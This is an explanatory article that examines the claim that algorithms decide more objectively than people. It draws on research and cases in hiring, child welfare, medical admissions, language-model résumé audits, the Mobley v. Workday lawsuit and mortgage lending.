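# The Claim That Algorithms Are More Objective Than Human Decision-Makers

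## What the claim says, who believes it, and how critics answer it

Employers, lenders, courts and public agencies use algorithms to make or guide decisions that people once made alone, such as whom to interview or whom to hold in jail before trial. An algorithm here means a fixed rule or a trained model that turns facts about a person into a score, a ranking or a decision. Examples range from a one-page points table to a large language model that processes CVs. Vendors and many of their customers argue that automation makes such decisions more objective because a computer isn't swayed by grudges or fatigue. Scholars of law, computing and social policy have disputed this for more than a decade, and a well-documented counterexample from a London medical school dates to the 1980s.

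Much of the dispute comes from confusing two claims. The strong claim is that automating a decision removes human bias from it. The law article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) opens by attributing this view to advocates of data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of records. The comparative claim is that a particular algorithm is less biased than the people who would otherwise decide. A single biased algorithm refutes the strong claim but not necessarily the comparative one, because the people it replaces may be more biased. Anyone who makes the comparative claim therefore needs a human baseline, meaning the measured decisions of the people the algorithm would replace or advise.

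### What "objective" can mean

People use "objective" to mean at least three things. One is consistency, which means applying the same rule to everyone. The opposite is noise, where similar cases get different decisions, as when two judges treat the same defendant differently. Another is freedom from prejudice, which means having no systematic bias against a group. A third is accuracy, or whether the predictions come true.

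A consistent rule can still be biased or inaccurate. If an employer rejects every applicant over fifty, any two clerks who apply that rule to the same forms will reject the same people, so there is no noise. The rule is still prejudiced, and it is also inaccurate if older applicants do the job as well as anyone. Choosing applicants by coin toss is unbiased, but the decisions are pure noise and don't predict who will do the job well.

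Accuracy is harder to judge when a score is used on more than one group. A score is calibrated if a given value means the same chance of the outcome in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high risk among those who did not go on to reoffend. A score can do well on calibration and badly on false positives, and this possibility is central to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use.

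Of the three properties, automation most plausibly delivers consistency, but even that depends on the product. A points table gives the same total for the same form every time. In *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, the campaign group Privacy International submitted identical CVs more than once and got different scores from the same algorithm. Generic AI-written CVs also scored higher than human-written ones, despite lacking obvious information.

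### How far people believe it

People seem to think that AI relies more on reason than humans do. In one experiment from *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 participants rated either a typical person or an AI on a scale from 1, for decisions based on feeling, to 9, for decisions based on reason. The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. These ratings don't show that people believe AI is fair, because a system without feelings can still be biased. A points table, for example, reproduces any bias its designer built into it.

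The best-known figures on fairness come from Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), for which Pew surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022, according to TechRepublic. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old then, so the results are not a guide to current opinion. They are still useful because Pew's questions happen to separate the three properties. On consistency, 47% thought AI would do better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would do worse. On accuracy, people were split, with 27% expecting AI to be better at spotting well-qualified applicants and 23% expecting it to be worse.

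Pew asked only the 79% of respondents who saw racial and ethnic bias in hiring as a problem whether more use of AI would make it better or worse. Of these, 53% said better and 13% said worse. Among Black respondents in that group, the figures were 47% and 20%. But two-thirds of all respondents said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions, most often because they thought it would miss the human side of an applicant.

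Answers to such questions also depend on what the respondent has just been thinking about. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the decision, and if human recruiters did. They randomised the order of the two questions. According to University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who had first considered human recruiters worried less about AI, and people who had first considered AI worried more about human recruiters. Both effects favour AI, though neither group had learned anything about how a real system performs. In University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel therefore warns that those who want the public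 to accept AI may dwell on the failings of human decision-makers instead of demonstrating that a specific system is fair.

Telling people that an algorithm is unbiased can backfire, however. In October 2025, the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* reported on a study by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler. Nearly 250 people completed an online job-application exercise, were accepted or rejected, and were then told that the decision came from an algorithm, a hiring manager, or a manager using an algorithm. Some were also told that the decider had made 1,000 decisions and was known not to be biased. This assurance helped when a manager was involved. When the algorithm had decided alone, participants who heard the assurance gave lower fairness ratings than those who did not.

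The sample was small for a design with so many combinations, so the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain. Still, the two experiments are easy enough to reconcile, because the Exeter respondents compared two kinds of decider in the abstract, while the Kansas participants had just received a verdict on themselves and then heard something close to a sales pitch. Setting matters as well. For courts, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people perceive machine adjudication as less fair than human judging.

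### How bias enters a rule

Whether the public is right to credit algorithms with fairness depends on how the algorithms work. The standard account is Barocas and Selbst's, which they applied to employers in July 2015 testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) said that formal procedures can leave less room for individual prejudice, but they called it "dangerously naïve" to believe that this would happen automatically. They rejected the strong claim but left the comparative one open.

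Their account starts with a choice made before there is any data. An employer wants "good" employees, but a model can only predict something measurable, so somebody has to choose a target variable, the outcome that stands in for what the employer cares about, such as sales, supervisors' ratings, or months before quitting. Reasonable people will disagree about which is best, and the options can differ greatly in how much they disadvantage a protected group. Choosing one requires a judgement about what the job is for, which cannot be settled by collecting more data.

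Bias can also enter through the training data, the past cases from which a model learns its rule. The labels on those cases, such as "hired" or "strong performer", may record earlier prejudice. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will learn to reject them too. If supervisors have underrated disabled staff, a model trained on their ratings will also underrate disabled people. People usually cite Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as an example.

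The sample can mislead even when every label is correct. A firm might have 900 younger employees and 100 older ones. Among the younger employees, holding a certain certificate correctly separates good performers from poor ones 80% of the time. Among the older ones, who entered the trade by other routes, it does so only half the time. A rule that favours certificate holders will be right about 720 younger employees and 50 older ones, or 77% overall. That figure looks respectable, but it hides that the rule is no better than chance for older employees. Barocas and Selbst expect this problem wherever a firm's past recruitment has left it with few examples of some group.

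The choice of features, the facts about each person that go into the model, raises a similar difficulty. Many employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university because they can look it up for free. Reputation is a weak indicator of job skills, and members of some protected groups attend famous universities at lower rates, so employers misjudge them more often. More detailed information would help, and Barocas and Selbst acknowledged that some companies had already used it to find good candidates whom others overlooked, and had become more diverse as a result. But this information costs money, and an employer may not think a better assessment of a minority of applicants is worth the expense.

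Proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about a protected trait, are a harder problem because the model may be working exactly as intended. Evolv, a company that predicted how long workers would stay in a job, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. In segregated cities that distance also correlates with race, so deleting race from the data would not have solved the problem. Evolv dropped the distance variable, but other firms kept using it. Barocas and Selbst conceded that there is no obvious point at which a variable's correlation with a protected group becomes too strong, or at which the variable is useful enough to keep regardless.

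American law gives limited help. Under disparate impact doctrine, a court can hold an employer liable for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Predicting something that matters for the job counts as a justification, and these models are built to do that. A plaintiff therefore has a better chance against an inaccurate model than against an accurate one that reproduces existing inequality.

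An employer could also do all this on purpose, by looking for innocent-looking proxies and using them to hide discrimination. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. They worry about it less because job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a bigoted employer gains little from such an expensive way of concealing it.

More recent work suggests that algorithms can become biased even without biased records. Researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models play a hiring game in which candidates came from four invented ethnic groups and were all equally likely to succeed in any job. Human players had already proved unlikely to hire another doctor from one group, the Tufa, after a single bad result with a Tufa doctor. Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that the models were more likely than people to develop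 such biases. This resembles the sampling problem, except that the decision-maker creates the skewed sample, because a group that is no longer hired can't correct its record.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

The London case shows several of these mechanisms. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's, wrote software to take over the first screening of applicants. The school wanted to save work and end inconsistencies in how staff made their choices. Franglen analysed those choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

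But the panel's choices had been biased. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and it lowered the scores of women and people with non-European names regardless of their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, published in the *British Medical Journal*, that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

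The program gave the school the consistency it wanted, but it also standardised the school's existing prejudice. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that it introduced no new bias. The case refutes the strong claim in this instance, but it gives critics of automation only limited support, because the human selectors were about as biased as the program. Selectors elsewhere may have been worse. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at the Westminster Medical School, which suggests that selection at other schools also deserved scrutiny. Settling the question would have required knowing who had applied.

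The program also left a written rule that an investigator could examine, which a committee rarely does. People had long suspected discrimination in medicine, and the rule provided proof. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) later builds a general argument on this difference. It notes that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extraordinarily hard for the legal system to know whether anyone has discriminated. But a written rule has this advantage only if somebody examines it. Many of the staff at St George's did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

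### O'Neil and Eubanks

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked as a data scientist in advertising, thought even Barocas and Selbst were too hopeful, because they seemed to assume that the people who build and deploy a model will notice when it discriminates. She wrote in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, that in her experience modellers checked whether a model had raised profit but did not measure how it affected the people it scored.

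Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) turned this into a broader thesis, that models are opinions embedded in mathematics. She gives the example of a parent who plans family dinners so that the children eat vegetables. The parent's model has a definition of success, and the children would define success quite differently if they were in charge. This is the target-variable problem again, with more emphasis on who gets to choose the target. It counts against any claim that a model is neutral, but not against the claim that models are more objective than people, since a hiring manager also has opinions about what makes a good employee and usually doesn't write them down.

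The political scientist Virginia Eubanks applied the argument to public services in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argued that automated systems let officials present political choices, such as how much help to give poor families and how closely to watch them, as technical ones. The systems also use records that mostly describe the poor, because county databases include families who rely on public clinics for therapy or drug treatment but not those who pay privately.

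Her leading example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since 2016 the county around Pittsburgh has used it to help its child-abuse hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. The tool uses county records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. By Eubanks's count, a quarter of its variables directly measured the use of means-tested benefits. The county cannot observe abuse directly, so the designers originally had the model predict whether a child would be reported again and whether the child would be placed in foster care. Both outcomes depend on what neighbours, teachers and officials do. If people report Black families more readily, a model that predicts reports will reflect that tendency as well as any real danger.

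The county did not really contest the point about data, and it gave up the strong claim to defend the comparative one. Erin Dalton, a senior county official, agreed that the county's records over-represent the poor and that all its data systems are biased, but maintained that they still help to protect children. The county also insisted that the score is only advice for call screeners and does not determine whether a child is removed.

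Later research on the racial gap partly supports both camps. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of screening decisions. They found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, and that workers, who often overrode it, reduced this to 9%. County officials objected that the tool had never been used alone. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan instead compared outcomes before and after the tool's introduction and found that racial disparities had narrowed. Two of the three had helped build the tool, which is a reason to treat the result with some care but not to dismiss it. The findings are compatible, since workers with the score may well do better than workers without it, while the score alone would do worse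 than either. If so, the claim that algorithms are more objective than people holds only when workers and the algorithm are combined.

### Miller's defence and Thomas's reply

The best-known popular defence of the comparative claim is *Want Less-Biased Decisions?* (2018) by Alex Miller, then a doctoral candidate at the Wharton business school. Miller granted that critics had done well to show that algorithms are not purely objective, but said they rarely asked how the same institutions would perform without algorithms. He reviewed research on mortgage lending, job screening, bail, child welfare and the choice of company directors, and argued that in each the algorithm was both more accurate and less biased than the people it was compared with. He quoted the *New York Times Magazine*, which had judged Allegheny's child-welfare tool "less bad at weighing biases than human screeners have been".

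Miller did not deny that these models had learned from prejudiced records, but he argued that people are worse. Since the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly found that very simple formulas predict better than experts in clinical settings. If human judgement is that poor, an algorithm can improve both accuracy and fairness, without the supposed trade-off between them.

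Miller's argument is a strong reply to the critics' failure to compare algorithms with human decision-makers, but it offers less evidence than it seems to. He gives five favourable cases and no unfavourable ones. The bail and boardroom results came from running models on past records, not from courts or companies that had adopted them. The job-screening study measured bias against candidates without referrals or prestigious degrees, which is not the same as bias by race or sex. Miller's conclusion is more careful than his headline, since he recommends keeping the existing process where an algorithm turns out to be more biased. Later sections examine several of his examples more closely.

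Rachel Thomas, a mathematician and data scientist, answered him soon afterwards. She agreed that people are very biased but objected to the framing. She argued that asking which of two poor options is less terrible distracts from how to design a better one, perhaps with people and software together. She also thought that comparing individual decisions overlooks that organisations use algorithms cheaply, on a large scale, and often with no appeal.

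Scale is the most interesting of these objections because it makes consistency a drawback. Suppose ten employers each have a 70% chance of rejecting an applicant, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If all ten buy the same screening tool, and it has a 70% chance of rejecting her, the chance that all ten reject her is 70%. Any single decision is equally biased in both cases. Thomas's example, from O'Neil's book, was a student with bipolar disorder who applied for summer work bagging groceries and was rejected by every shop, all of which used the same personality test. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that researchers have since found this kind of shared rejection in the records of one large hiring vendor.

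Thomas also doubted that people with the power to overrule an algorithm would feel able to do so. The Allegheny screeners evidently did. But in an experiment with 528 participants, people who screened CVs alongside a racially biased AI favoured the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*).

Her last point was about what happens after a mistake. Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed. When Arkansas began using software to set disabled people's home care hours, Dobbs lost 20 hours a week and could get no explanation. Only a court case revealed that the software contained errors affecting people with cerebral palsy.

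## Hiring: résumé screening by people and by models

### How employers treat similar applications

Hiring is a good place to test the comparative claim because researchers can measure how employers behave without asking them. In a correspondence experiment, they send fictitious applications, randomly vary details such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent most vacancies four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other.

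Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is about one lost contact for every 48 applications with Black names. Earlier experiments mostly found larger proportional gaps. Kline and colleagues cite a review in which white applicants received 36% more callbacks, compared with 9% more in this experiment. They suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than others.

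Discrimination also varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than about 5% of the companies it flags. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back.

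So human hiring has no single baseline. A screening tool with a racial gap of one point would narrow the gap at the worst companies and widen it at the best ones. An employer can't tell from the national average a vendor quotes which of these applies to it.

The baseline isn't purely human either, since the applications went through online portals, many of them run by outside vendors. Gaps varied little between vendors' portals, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. Software could still make a small contribution at every company. Kline and colleagues also found much smaller racial gaps at companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers. If central recruiting is the reason, some employers could reduce bias by centralising recruitment, without using an algorithm.

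### Amazon's recruiting tool

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years. By 2015 the company had realised that the programs were not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

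According to the Reuters report, as quoted on the blog Super Punch, Amazon's tool gave lower ratings to graduates of two women's colleges and to applicants whose résumés contained the word "women's", such as the captain of a women's chess club. Amazon edited the programs to ignore these terms, but could not be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. This is the proxy problem, and banning particular words is a poor remedy for it because nearly every word on a résumé carries a little information about who wrote it.

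The tool was biased and, according to Arab News, which carried the Reuters story, was also returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. The case refutes the strong claim for this tool but provides little evidence about the comparative claim, because the report gave no figures on how Amazon's own recruiters treated the same women.

### Imitating past hires or exploring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) provides a much better comparison. It uses records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about 90% of the interviews they granted did not lead to a hire. Li and colleagues built two models to screen applicants in the recruiters' place, trained both on applications from 2016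 and 2017, and tested them on later ones.

Their first model used supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases with known outcomes. It estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and selected those with the highest estimates. As far as Li and colleagues know, most commercial hiring algorithms work this way. Such a model may pass over applicants unlike those in its past cases, and if it never selects them, it gets no data on how they would have done.

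Their second model added a bonus for unfamiliarity. Its score for an applicant was

score = p + 1.96 × B

where p is the estimated chance of being hired and B measures how unusual the applicant's characteristics are compared with the training data. B is large for someone with a background that few past interviewees shared, and it shrinks as the model sees more people like them. Suppose one applicant has p = 0.20 and B = 0.02, while another has p = 0.17 and B = 0.06. (These numbers are invented.) The supervised model would pick the first. The exploring model would score them at about 0.24 and 0.29 and pick the second, because she might turn out to be much better than the estimate suggests and the interview would improve later estimates. After every 100 applicants, Li and colleagues updated both models with the results of the interviews that had actually taken place.

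Each model had to select as many people as the recruiters did. The results were very different:

| | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Women | Hired, of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters' choices | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

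The supervised model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, and the exploring model more than doubled it. Both selected more women than the recruiters did, and both seem to have been far better at finding people the firm would hire. The two models had the same starting data and target variable, so the racial difference comes from one added term in a formula. The supervised model also seems to have overlooked good candidates, since the exploring model selected nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants with only a modest drop in estimated hires.

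The composition figures are reliable because the firm recorded its applicants' race and sex. The hire rates are less certain because nobody knows whether the firm would have hired the applicants it never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred this from similar applicants who were interviewed, which works only if recruiters didn't choose whom to interview based on résumé details missing from the data.

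Two further checks support the ranking, though not necessarily the size of the advantage. Among people who really were interviewed, Li and colleagues compared the half that the supervised model ranked highest with the half that recruiters would have been most likely to pick. Where the two disagreed, the firm hired about 17% of the model's choices and 7% of the recruiters'. (The recruiters' ranking was itself an estimate, from a model of their past decisions.)

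The other check relied on the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. On comparable jobs, a fairly lenient recruiter, at the 75th percentile, passed 50% more applicants than a fairly strict one, at the 25th. Automation should remove this kind of noise. Strictness did not improve judgement, because the applicants whom strict recruiters passed were no more likely to be hired. Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had drawn a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. This result points in the same direction, but the difference is small compared with its margin of error and much smaller than the gap between 27% and 10%.

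The target is also a problem, because "hired" means that the firm's managers made an offer and the applicant accepted. Both models therefore inherit any bias in those managers' judgement. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results show whether a model can improve the firm's decisions by the firm's own standard. They had job-performance ratings for only 296 people in the training data, too few to build a model on.

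Both models used race and sex as inputs, which would raise legal difficulties in practice. When Li and colleagues removed these inputs from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' level, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so the model had treated Asian applicants as familiar when race was an input. Without that information, their educational and work histories made them look unusual, and they received larger exploration bonuses.

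Whether the exploring model is unbiased depends on the test. It gave more opportunities to groups that the recruiters passed over, and most of the people it selected for that reason seem to have been no worse. But it would probably fail Kline and colleagues' test, because changing only an applicant's race could change the score. The data can't determine which test matters more, so an employer has to decide.

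### Language models as recruiters

Many newer tools use large language models, which can rate a résumé without being trained on the employer's records. Researchers can test them as Kline and colleagues tested employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real entry-level job postings and pairs of candidates who were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

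GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It approved only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, and the difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. Gao and colleagues describe this gap as larger than the human one, for which they use 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' own headline figure is 2.1 points, so it is safer to say that the model was about as biased as large employers.

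Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. The largest gap was in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, was close to neutral. Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is the extra training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, though they did not test this. They regard bias in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

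An average gap near zero can also hide inconsistency. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, although only the name differed. The most consistent of the later models did so in about 2% of pairs. Gao and colleagues had set the models to always give the same answer to the same input, so the differences were not random variation between runs.

Other audits differ on the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six downloadable models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, using differently worded job advertisements. "Agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as drive and assertiveness, led the models to give women lower scores. Language about cooperation partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-white candidates.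 That effect was larger, at 0.65 to 0.76 compared with 0.31 for women, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation).

The two audits may not contradict each other, because a model could easily pass one and fail the other. *Linguistic Triggers* traces most of its effect to an explicit label of the candidate's demographic group, whereas Gao and colleagues supplied only names. The advertisements also differed, since Gao and colleagues did not choose theirs for loaded wording.

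*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés with names to identical ones without, and finds that adding a name did not shift scores in a consistent direction. One version of Claude scored a strong finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A version of Gemini scored a weak résumé for a fraud-related job lower with names from all three groups. A version of ChatGPT raised an underqualified candidate's score only when the name suggested the candidate was Black.

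The audits make it hard to defend any general statement about language models and hiring bias, including the common claim that they copy the prejudices in their training text. When only the names on résumés differ, several recent models show smaller gaps between groups than large employers do. But an employer would need to test the exact model, instructions and advertisements it plans to use, and test them again after an update. None of these audits examined a commercial product in use at a company.

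### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

Vendors often answer such findings by saying that a person makes the final decision. The most direct test of that safeguard is the University of Washington experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which people followed an AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set the racial bias in its recommendations. Participants who worked alone, or with an AI that had no racial bias, chose candidates from different groups at about equal rates. The bias in the other participants' choices therefore came from the recommendations, and leaving the final decision to a person did not prevent it.

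Ninety per cent was the upper end of the range, and participants in a study have less at stake than a recruiter who will have to work with the person hired. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County reduced their tool's racial gap by overriding it. But Li and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others which found that firms made worse hires when managers departed from an algorithm's suggestions. An employer should want recruiters to follow a tool that is less biased than they are and resist one that is more biased. Recruiters usually can't tell which kind they have, because a biased ranking of ten résumés looks much like an unbiased one.

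### Mobley v. Workday

A US federal court is now considering the question of who makes the decision. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday says the claims are false.

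According to Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025), Mobley argues that Workday acted as an "agent" of his prospective employers, rather than as an employer itself, and that its recommendation system had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue. In May 2025 it provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

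In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). The ruling lets the plaintiffs try to prove their allegations. The court has not decided whether to approve a class action, although some coverage described the ruling as approval.

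On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In its filing, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, which compare résumés with job postings or bring up past applicants.

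In the other paper, Workday asks the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It argues that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the great majority of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

One of Workday's arguments uses a rough human baseline. It says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. One might expect a difference if the software were responsible. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and people who join a lawsuit are not a random sample of applicants. A proper comparison would need rejection rates by age and race at both sets of employers, for applicants with similar qualifications.

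Legislators have started to address the question of responsibility separately. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law does not settle what a vendor owes to applicants.

No court has found that Workday's software is biased. Judge Lin is due to hear both of the company's November filings on 9 March 2027.

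## Credit: automated lending compared with loan officers

### Why lenders turned to scores

For much of the twentieth century, an American who wanted a loan had to persuade a loan officer, who judged character as well as income. Many lenders discounted a wife's earnings or asked a woman for a male co-signer. Companies that sold statistical scoring, such as Fair Isaac, founded in 1956, offered a formula that would count only what had predicted repayment in the past. The law also encouraged the move to formulas. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the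 rules under the act. A formula can easily leave out race and sex, though permitted facts may still act as proxies for them.

A lender decides both whether to lend and how much to charge, and automation has a different record on each.

### Mortgage prices

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace compared the mortgage rates charged by conventional lenders and by "fintech" lenders, which take applications online and process them largely by algorithm. Because a higher rate may simply reflect a higher risk of default, the researchers made use of how that risk is priced in the American market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy many mortgages and take on the risk of default. They charge lenders for this according to a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers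 fall in the same cell, the lender can't justify charging one of them more on the basis of credit risk.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers still paid more for mortgages than others of equivalent risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. On loans that Fannie and Freddie bought, the gap was about as large at fintechs as at other lenders. Fintechs did a little better on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which many people with small deposits use. On FHA loans from 2009 to 2015, the usual gap was 4 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for home purchases and 1 to 2 for refinancing, and the gap at fintechs was only about one basis point smaller. Five basis points cost about $100 a year on a $200,000 loan. In 2018–2019, fintechs had a smaller gap only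 on FHA refinancing.

These results are weaker than the ones people usually quote. Fortune's *minority home buyers can get better mortgage rates from algorithms* (2019) relied on an early draft when it reported that the gap was 40% smaller at algorithmic lenders. The published version doesn't support such a general claim.

A gap in rates can persist without a loan officer who dislikes the applicant, because pricing algorithms are designed to make a profit and a borrower who collects only one quote will often accept a worse rate. According to Fortune, Bartlett's explanation is that fintechs' algorithms infer that minority applicants are less likely to shop around. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* also points to weak competition between lenders. An algorithm could estimate both shopping habits and local competition from an applicant's neighbourhood without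 using race. This explanation of the prices is plausible, although Bartlett and colleagues did not examine the lenders' code.

The economists Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo, who have studied the same market, object that interest rates are only part of the price. Borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate, or less upfront for a higher one, and those short of cash will tend to choose the higher rate. The objection is fair, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In later work with Daniel Ringo, they found that Black and Hispanic borrowers in 2018–2019 paid 1 and 2 basis points more in interest, respectively, for no visible reason. They also paid slightly more upfront, by $40 and $80 on a $200,000 loan.

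### Mortgage approvals

That later work is mainly about who gets a mortgage at all. Most US lenders run each application through an automated underwriting system, which recommends approval or further review without using race or neighbourhood. The lender's staff then make the final decision and can be stricter than the software. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application records to separate the software's recommendations from the staff's decisions.

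Lenders turned down about 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Much of the gap was already in the software's recommendations, because Black and Hispanic applicants tended to have lower credit scores and larger debts. After adjusting for those recommendations and the risk factors on file, the 2024 working-paper version found that denial rates were about 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, and about 1 point higher for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

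Prejudice may not explain all of the remaining gap. The lenders most lenient towards white applicants had almost no unexplained racial gap, while strict lenders had larger gaps. Bhutta and colleagues infer that strict lenders were reacting to risks missing from the researchers' data, such as low savings. Other economists disagree. Giacoletti and colleagues found a 7-point gap between Black and white applicants, though they did not control for credit score or debt. They attributed at least half of this gap to unequal treatment because of how it varied within each month.

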